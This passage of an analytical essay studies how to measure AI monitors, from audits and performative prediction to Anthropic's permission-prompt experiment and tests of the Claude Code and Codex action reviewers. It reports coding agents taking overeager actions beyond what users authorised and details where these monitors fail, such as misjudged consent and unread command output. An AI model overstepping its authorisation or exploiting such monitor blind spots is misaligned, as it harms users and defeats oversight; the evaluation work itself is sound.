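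Using recorded damage as the label creates a different error. Blocks prevent damage, so the actions that most needed blocking look safe in the data. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes this error in medicine. A score that predicts blood clots prompts doctors to treat patients with high blood pressure, and the treatment lowers their risk. Anyone who then refits the score to the new records will underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

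*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding labels where human experts decide consistently, which partly repairs the problem. This helps if the experts agree because they are right. If they share a mistaken belief about some kind of command, the new monitor will learn the mistake.

### When people adapt to the response

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when decisions based on it change the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. A monitor may instead make the outcome it predicts less likely, because a response can deter misuse.

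Suppose that 40% of a certain kind of request would be misuse if the operator never responded. Higher scores bring stronger responses, which deter some people, and the actual share of misuse falls to 0.4 − 0.5s, where s is the monitor's score as a proportion. A score of 0.4 reduces misuse to 20%. If the operator retrains the monitor on that result, the score drops to 0.2, the response weakens and misuse rises to 30%. The next two rounds of retraining give 25% and 27.5%, and the process settles at about 26.7%, where the score equals the actual share.

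Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. They prove that retraining reaches it if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If deterrence in the example were stronger, say 1.2 instead of 0.5, retraining would swing between 0 and 40% indefinitely.

A monitor at the stable point is perfectly calibrated, but its score is a poor guide to what would happen under a different response. An operator who took 27% to be the underlying risk and stopped responding would face a 40% risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected there do not contradict the model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence events, but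 shows that they are often undesirable.

Adaptation can reduce sensitivity too. Suppose the operator lowers the blocking threshold from 4 to 3, so the system blocks actions that score between 3 and 4 instead of sending them to review. If nobody adapts, the system blocks 50 bad actions a day instead of 16, and 135 harmless ones instead of 3. If users then change their behaviour and the mean score of bad actions falls from 3 to 2, d′ also falls from 3 to 2, even though the monitor is the same. The system again blocks 16 bad actions a day, but it still blocks 135 harmless ones.

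Fewer hits can also mean that misuse has fallen. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that some predictions, such as medical ones, are made to help prevent the predicted outcome. The number of flags can fall because people have stopped misusing the system or because they have become harder to detect, so the operator needs an estimate of the misses to tell which has happened.

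### Auditing below the threshold

The most direct way to estimate misses is to check a random sample of unflagged actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether staff still understand research that AI has done, and recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling (drawing separately from each group). A monitor's operator can group actions by the monitor's scores.

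Suppose that the operator audits 10% of actions scoring from 2 to 3 and 1% of those scoring below 2.

| Score | Actions a day | Share checked | Number checked | Bad actions found, on average | Weight of each find | Estimated bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 185 | 100% | 185 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,172 | 10% | 217 | 3.4 | 10 | 34 |
| Below 2 | 97,643 | 1% | 976 | 0.16 | 100 | 16 |

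Each bad action found counts as 1 divided by its chance of being checked, so one found in the 10% sample counts as ten. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. On average, it gives the correct count of 50 misses and the true hit rate of 50%. It works with any sampling rates, provided every action has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The system must select and record the sample when the actions occur, because the response rule in the example logs nothing below a score of 2.

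The audits add 1,193 checks a day to the existing 185. The sampling rates are well chosen. For rare events, the best sampling rate for each group is proportional to the square root of its share of bad cases, which here gives a ratio of almost exactly 10 to 1. Spreading the same number of checks evenly over all unflagged actions would take about 2.2 times as many days to reach the same precision.

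A single day's estimate is still too noisy to be of much use. On about 85% of days, the audit finds no bad actions with scores below 2, and the estimated hit rate is typically around 60%. On most other days it finds one, which adds 100 to the estimated misses and lowers the estimated hit rate to about 27%. After 30 days, the estimate would usually be between about 43% and 59%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical data. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected hit rate would have been 87% instead of 57%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86.

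Weighting also magnifies auditors' mistakes. If auditors wrongly call one harmless action in 1,000 bad, they will make about one such mistake a day among the 976 low-scoring actions they review. With a weight of 100, that mistake adds about 100 misses that never happened, and the estimated hit rate drops to about 25%. So a second person should check every low-scoring action that auditors call bad.

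A weaker check on unflagged actions has the opposite effect. Suppose people review flagged actions, but a language model audits the rest and recognises only half of the bad ones. The operator would then estimate 25 misses and a hit rate of 67%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a diagnostic test look more accurate on both groups.

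### What an audit without finds can rule out

If a share p of actions is bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a search that finds nothing puts the upper 95% confidence limit on p at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

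After one day of 976 audits that find no bad actions, the upper limit on the rate of bad actions among those scoring below 2 is 0.31%, or about 300 a day. The true number is 16. If the monitor missed 300 there, plus the 34 or so between 2 and 3, its hit rate would be only 13%, and one day of audits can't rule that out. Thirty days of audits that find none would lower the limit to about 10 a day.

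The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 50 of the 976 audited actions involved payments, up to 6% of low-scoring payments could be bad.

A small number of audits is enough when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The operator in the example would need about 28,000 audits for the same chance of finding at least one bad action with a score below 2.

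An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate when the operator has to choose a response. After 300 audits without a find, the limit would be 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. At the costs in the example, logging breaks even at odds of 1 to 225, so an operator who treated the limit as the actual share would log everything. That would cost about $19,500 a day and avert about $700 of harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to cautious upper limits and recommends combining the new data with everything already known, which here would include earlier months' audits.

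### Re-scored, planted and spared cases

Three other methods can supply some of what audits miss, or supply it more cheaply.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring stored cases | How a new monitor or threshold would have treated past actions | Outcomes of blocked actions, or how users would have adapted | Storage, computing and the privacy risk of keeping records |
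| Planting known bad cases | The hit rate on those cases, and whether reviewers act on the flags | The base rate, or the hit rate on bad actions nobody thought to plant | Staff time to write realistic cases and keep them from doing harm |
| Sparing a random group the usual response | What happens without the response, and how much harm the response prevents | Misses outside the spared group | The harm that the spared cases do |

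Re-scoring is the safest method because it doesn't affect live traffic. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses it to compare four decision rules on the archived findings of AI code auditors. To find out which of two monitors catches more bad actions in the same stored set, people need to label only the cases on which the monitors disagree. This doesn't reveal the bad actions that both monitors missed. D'Amour points out that nobody can rerun a past human decision under different conditions, so re-scoring tests the monitor but not the reviewers.

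Planted cases can test both, and they need far fewer checks than audits. If the operator plants 100 bad actions and the monitor flags 50, the 95% interval for the hit rate on such actions is about 40% to 60%. A month of audits would take nearly 36,000 checks to reach roughly the same precision. But staff may plant cases that are more obvious than real misuse, so the measured hit rate could be too high. The operator must also count planted cases separately from real ones. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke failures.

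Sparing a random group is the only one of these methods that shows what would have happened without the response. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call such a group a holdout set and write the total cost as

n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n),

where N is the number of cases, n is the number spared, k₁ is the average cost of a spared case and k₂(n) is the average cost of the others. The second average falls as n grows, because more data make a better score. Under their assumptions, the total cost can grow more slowly than the number of cases, in proportion to N^(2/3). If the operator never updates the score, or updates it on cases that the score has already influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to N.

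The selection has to be random. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who received a score but happened to go untreated, and actions that reviewers chose to approve can't replace a random group either. To measure deterrence, the operator would need to exempt whole accounts from the response instead of single actions, since users adapt to what usually happens to them.

In the 100,000-action example, suppose the operator only logs 5% of the 166 actions a day that would otherwise go to review. About 8 actions would run without review each day, 1.7 of them bad. After subtracting the reviews saved, this costs about $950 a day. That may be acceptable if a bad action never does much more than $1,000 of damage, but an average can fail to reflect a rare disaster. If one bad action in 1,000 did $10 million of damage, these unreviewed actions would add about $17,000 a day in expected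 losses, even though no such disaster would occur in 19 months out of 20.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that sparing can't be used where even one case without a score would be unacceptable, which they call an infinite k₁. They contrast this with conditions such as tooth decay, for which ordinary care is often adequate. An operator might therefore spare deletions that a backup can reverse, but not payments, or messages that expose customers' data.

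For those actions, the operator can compare two responses that both protect people. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some human decision-makers, chosen at random, receive advice from an AI system and others do not. Researchers can estimate the difference in how well the two groups classify cases, even though refused cases have no outcome. An operator could likewise show the monitor's score to the reviewers of a random half of the flagged actions, and a person would still check every action before it ran. The method assumes that a decision about one case does not affect the outcome of another, an assumption that would fail if users learned from each other's blocks.

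## Laboratory experiments on people who receive alarms

When a system responds to a flag by asking a person, that person is a second detector with their own sensitivity and threshold. The outcome then depends on both detectors and on how the first affects the second. Psychologists have studied such pairs since the 1960s, mostly with pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners in mind.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the machine and the person as two noisy channels whose errors partly overlap. They showed that the best alarm threshold for the two together depends partly on the person's workload and way of checking alarms. It therefore differs from the threshold designers usually pick, which gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms.

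The 100,000-action example shows how this can happen. Suppose every flagged action goes to a single reviewer, who has about six hours a day to review them. The catch rates in the table are assumptions.

| Monitor's threshold | Actions to review | Share that are bad | Time for each | Bad actions flagged | Share of those the reviewer catches | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 185 | 27% | 2 minutes | 50 | 90% | 45 |
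| 2 | 2,357 | 3.6% | 9 seconds | 84 | 50% | 42 |

Lowering the threshold raises the monitor's hit rate from 50% to 84%, but the monitor and reviewer together stop fewer bad actions. The change helps only if the hurried reviewer still catches at least 54% of the bad actions flagged. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal this loss. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, reports that Sorkin and Woods also showed that a person working with a machine may outperform an unaided person only if the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

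A flag should also change the person's threshold for calling an action bad. With the monitor's threshold at 3, the odds that a flagged action is bad are 1 to 2.7, compared with about 1 to 2,000 for an unflagged one. Someone who reviews both kinds should therefore require about 740 times as much evidence for an unflagged action, if their evidence is independent of the monitor's. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people move their threshold in the right direction in response to an aid's output, but not far enough.

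### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. People who have heard many false alarms respond to the next alarm more slowly, or not at all. Wickens and Colcombe call this loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect, after a 1983 book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms.

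*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each of 80 half-minute trials, they had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range. These failures occurred in 40 of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

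| Alarm | d′ of the students' answers | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The two faulty alarms were equally sensitive and differed only in threshold. After a standard correction for rates of 0 and 100%, each has a d′ of 1.4, with criteria of 1.5 for the alarm that missed failures and −1.5 for the one that sounded falsely. Yet the students' own d′ was 0.57 lower with the alarm that sounded falsely. A change in an alarm's threshold can therefore appear as a change in the sensitivity of the alarm and the person together. An operator who calculates d′ only from the reviewers' final decisions could mistake a badly placed threshold for a poor monitor.

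False alarms weakened compliance, as the theory predicts. Students who had heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect alarm. But false alarms also weakened reliance. The alarm that produced them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked worse during those periods than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage general trust more than misses do because people notice false alarms at once but can overlook a miss.

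Each group had only about eight students, so the difference in tracking error between the two faulty alarms (243 against 182) could be due to chance. An earlier experiment supports the finding on reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew simulated drones (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms made people look more at the raw readings and less at their other tasks.

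Wickens and Colcombe got a contrary result. Twelve student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft, helped by an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. Another twelve used an alert with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group did better at both tasks, with a d′ of 3.38 instead of 1.89 for spotting conflicts and a tracking error of 245 instead of 274. Their alert was only slightly more sensitive, with a d′ of 1.54 instead of 1.33. In some conditions the second group responded about a second later, when a conflict would have been easier to judge, but Wickens and Colcombe say much of the gain remains unexplained.

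The number of false alarms may account for some of the disagreement. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was 80% and the alarms' precision was 56%. For the second group of pilots, the rate was 40% and the precision was about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems whose precision is well below 50%, such as the review queue above, whose precision is 27%. The evidence is mixed even at moderate false-alarm rates. In a dissertation with four experiments on the same type of cockpit display, Colcombe found that more false alarms worsened performance on both tracking and a memory task.

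### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

An alarm can also indicate how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these likelihood alarms in 1988. People did a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Wickens and Colcombe note that the alarms improved people's judgments of the numbers when tracking was difficult, but did not improve their tracking.

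Their own pilots were no more accurate overall with a graded alert. Each pilot used a two-level alert and a three-level one, which added a milder warning for close cases. In the first experiment, tracking was slightly worse with three levels (an error of 282 instead of 265), and in the second, the graded alert reduced accuracy when tracking was difficult. Colcombe's dissertation also found that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a low threshold.

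The design of the middle level may explain this result. In the first experiment, it covered 10 conflicts and 11 harmless encounters, and in the second, 10 of each. About half of all encounters were conflicts, so the milder warning barely changed the odds that an encounter was a conflict. In the 100,000-action example, by contrast, the odds that an action is bad are about 20 times as high at a score of 4 as at a score of 3. A reviewer would learn something useful from those scores if they were calibrated.

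### Why people miss what they rarely see

If a person checks every action, rather than only those a monitor selects, very few of the actions they check will be bad. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched images somewhat like those on a baggage scanner. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among other objects. Half of them worked under the usual conditions, with these results. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the average rates.

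| Images with a target | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled but sensitivity stayed the same, because people became less willing to say that a target was there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and could be due to chance. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

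The other ten people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, they missed 27% of targets before corrections and 10% after, and their false alarm rate stayed at 0.03%. Many of the misses were therefore slips by people who had seen the target but had already pressed "absent". Fleck and Mitroff also cite a study of radiologists which found that rarity had no significant effect. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, whereas the people in this experiment took less than three seconds.

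Inattention may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their statistical comparisons, rarity added little to the prediction of errors once mind wandering was known, although they conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. People whose minds had wandered made more misses and also more false alarms. This suggests a loss of sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion, so the meta-analysis may not describe what happens in long, dull sessions.

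Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count milder cases as the rare kind. A reviewer of AI actions seldom learns whether an approval was right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how reluctant such a reviewer would become to flag an action.

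A monitor that selects cases for review counteracts the rarity effect. In the example, it raises the share of bad actions among the cases the reviewer sees from 0.1% to 27%. Lowering its threshold to 2 cuts that share to 3.6%, which is in the range where people in these experiments missed far more. Particular kinds of misconduct may still be very rare in a well-filtered queue. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

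Researchers have had little success in removing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, found that planting known targets throughout the task, with feedback, reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted. An operator who plants bad actions to measure reviewers' hit rate, and tells them the results, may therefore raise that rate for the planted kinds but barely change it for others.

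### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Coding agents that ask permission before each step put their users in this position, because nearly every request is harmless and the user is usually busy with something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared these users with the classifier that monitors the agent.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave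 the commands to the classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
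| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' and the classifier's errors partly overlap, as in Sorkin and Woods's model. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the errors were independent. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would therefore have stopped only 6 more commands. If the testers had instead made the final decision on the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did here, 800 would have run. People who saw only flagged commands would probably be more careful, since they would have fewer prompts to read and a warning on each, but the experiment did not test this.

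Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked through prompts quickly, some of the drop would come from differences between testers rather than from how long they had worked.

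The 13.6% hit rate is a precise estimate for this setting because it comes from 1,053 testers (the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%). Anthropic did not publish how often the same testers refused harmless prompts, so their d′ is unknown.

| If testers refused this share of harmless prompts | Their d′ would be | Their c would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 |

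In the top row, the testers can distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but hardly ever refuse anything, while in the bottom row they cannot distinguish them at all. The middle row uses the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work, but those are different people on different tasks, and some of their refusals are presumably correct. The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for the classifier in these sessions, and a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests on employees' actions found few false blocks, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

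The decline over a session is just as ambiguous. If refusals of harmless prompts fell from 3% to about 0.5% over the same period, d′ would have stayed at 0.9, and testers would only have become more willing to approve. If those refusals stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2, which would mean testers had largely stopped telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Other evidence makes it plausible that people approve out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do push back when asked about something larger. But a plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous, so the two rates measure different judgements. In a survey of 201 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close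 look. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of seven types of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention. People who paid less attention would miss problems because they failed to notice them, and the survey cannot distinguish this from approving out of habit.

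Testers may also have approved a command they recognised as dangerous because they were in a test environment, with no project of their own to protect, and thought a refusal would prevent almost no harm. Developers protecting their own work might refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the result in the post that announced the classifier as the default for most individual subscribers. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which offers some protection against bias. The choice of commands could still favour the classifier, since Anthropic designed it to block destructive and irreversible actions. Small flaws of this kind could not reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the size of the gap for real users on their own projects is uncertain.

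A repeat of the experiment could include harmless commands that look unusual and count how many of them testers refuse, which would make it possible to calculate d′. It could also delay each approved command for a few seconds and let testers take the approval back, much as Fleck and Mitroff let people reverse an answer. Testers who had read the command and approved it out of habit would probably take back many approvals, while those who had never read it would take back few.

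## Tests of AI reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a second AI model approve a coding agent's commands in place of a person. In an Anthropic study, paid testers refused so few dangerous commands that a model doesn't have to be very good to do better. Both companies have published test results for their AI reviewers, but most of the figures measure what the system did with an action rather than what the reviewer detected.

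### How the two reviewers work

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic exempts file reads and edits to project files from checks, because reading a file changes nothing and users can reverse the edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a filter that outputs one word and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason carefully before giving a verdict.

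The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. It left out the output because that text may contain planted instructions. With both included, the classifier did worse on actions where the agent had overstepped. A version that read only the commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

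The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what a command really does and how to judge whether the user authorised it. The editable part holds the policy, originally in three slots: which servers and repositories to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic's current configuration guide divides the blocking rules into "hard deny" rules, which nothing the user says can lift, and "soft deny" rules, which an exception or an explicit request can lift. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push, which overwrites shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

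The system can also respond differently to the same classifier depending on when it flags a problem. The classifier checks work that the agent hands to a helper agent, and checks the helper's actions again before the results come back. The system can stop the work if the classifier flags it at the handover, but only adds a warning to the results if the classifier flags the helper's actions at the end.

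Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can edit certain files but by default can't use the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer decides whether the action should run and explains why. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, lists four fields in the result: a risk level from low to critical, a rating of the user's authorisation from unknown to high, the outcome and the rationale. The response rule uses the first two. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them sufficiently.

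The first version of the reviewer used only a risk score. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the description of the code change that introduced the reviewer, describes a rule that automatically approves actions scoring below 80. A single score can't distinguish a dangerous action that the user requested from a milder one that nobody requested. The newer version has separate fields for danger and permission. However, a fixed threshold is easy to inspect and change, whereas the current reviewer outputs the decision itself.

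| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most actions other than file reads and project edits | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| Evidence it reads | The user's messages and the agent's commands | These, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant command output |
| What it returns | Block or allow, with a reason for a block | Risk, authorisation, outcome and rationale |
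| Denials that stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

### What the reasoning stage adds

Anthropic's March 2026 tests included 10,000 employee calls, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (which Anthropic calls overeager), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The d′ columns below combine each miss rate with the false-alarm rate in the same row.

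| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | d′ | Misses, synthetic leaks | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | 1.8% | 3.5 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | 5.7% | 4.2 |

For the overeager actions, the calculation is as follows:

- First stage: z(0.934) − z(0.085) = 1.51 + 1.37 = 2.9
- Both stages: z(0.83) − z(0.004) = 0.95 + 2.65 = 3.6

The criterion c also rises, from −0.1 to 0.8, so the full pipeline needs stronger evidence to block an action. If only the criterion had changed, d′ would have stayed at 2.9, and cutting false alarms to 0.4% would have raised misses to about 41%, but they rose to 17%. For the synthetic leaks, changing only the criterion would have raised misses to 21%, but the actual rate was 5.7%. The reasoning stage therefore appears both to distinguish bad actions from harmless ones better than the filter does and to need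 stronger evidence to block.

This conclusion depends on the scores being normally distributed with equal spread. If the scores of bad actions were about two and a half times as spread out as those of harmless ones, a single monitor with a stricter threshold could produce nearly the same results. Two points aren't enough to rule this out. Anthropic could check by recording the probability that the filter assigns to "yes" and plotting its whole ROC curve. If the full pipeline's result lay above that curve, the reasoning stage would have improved the pipeline's ability to tell bad actions from harmless ones.

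The small number of overeager actions is another limitation. The full pipeline's 17% miss rate has an interval of roughly 9% to 30%, which gives a d′ between about 3.2 and 4.0 even if the false-alarm rate is exact. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 2.4%, which can't be ruled out with 52 cases, changing only the threshold would give 24% misses, which is within the full pipeline's interval. The 1,000 synthetic leaks are stronger evidence on this point, although invented leaks may be easier to recognise than real ones.

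The harmless and bad actions also come from different sources. The 10,000 calls are ordinary work, most of which looks nothing like a dangerous command. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may miss more often. The d′ of 3.6 therefore measures how well the classifier separates noticed overeager actions from routine work. It would be lower if every harmless call were a legitimate deletion or a requested forced push.

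### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

The filter's misses account for 6.6 of the 17 percentage points. The other 10.4 points are actions that the filter flagged but the reasoning stage let through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but allowed the action because of a permission that didn't cover it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force push. Approving one action also doesn't mean approving every similar action later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

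In these cases, the classifier recognised the danger, but the decision to allow the action was wrong. The 17% figure combines them with cases in which the classifier noticed nothing, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. If, for example, 6 of the 9 missed actions were of this kind, the classifier would have recognised the danger in 49 of the 52 actions (94%), while the system blocked only 43 (83%).

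It helps to record whether a command is dangerous separately from whether the user consented to it, because errors in the two judgements call for different repairs. This is true even if one counts the consent error as a failure of detection, on the grounds that a forced push the user asked for isn't bad in the first place. A classifier that already recognises 94% of dangerous commands would gain little from better recognition. It would help more to tighten what counts as consent, or to ignore consent for the worst actions. Anthropic now ignores consent for data leaks, which are a hard deny. A user who wants to send the data must leave auto mode or run the command personally. An ambiguous remark can't override this rule, but the rule also blocks transfers that the user has clearly requested.

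In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the consent judgement on its own. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The targets that a request covered were next to similar ones that it didn't. A request might cover a user's stale job for one ticket but not the job for a neighbouring ticket. Cancelling either job takes much the same command, so the classifier has to distinguish them by what the user meant.

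The classifier examined 160 of the agent's actions. It missed 64 of the 91 bad ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%). This gives a d′ of z(0.297) − z(0.319), or about −0.1, which is no better than guessing.

Part of the explanation may be that the classifier lacks the evidence it needs. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a specific job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up, because it doesn't read the search results. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the results keeps planted instructions away from the classifier.

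Ji and colleagues say that their result isn't comparable with the 17%, because they designed their test around the limits of what the user had authorised. They also used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Errors in the labels would lower d′ somewhat, but are very unlikely to have lowered it from near 3.6 to the value they measured. The two sets of results are compatible if the classifier is good at recognising dangerous kinds of action but poor at judging the scope of a request.

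Ji and colleagues also compared low-impact settings with high-impact ones, such as a queue of production jobs. Their figures for this comparison include actions that auto mode exempts from the classifier.

| Setting | Bad actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | 12% | 9% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| High impact | 25% | 35% | −0.3 | 0.5 |

When the stakes were higher, the system blocked more actions of every kind but was no better at choosing which ones to block. An operator who looked only at the first column would see the hit rate double. The mix of tasks and actions differed between the settings, so the classifier's threshold may not explain the whole change.

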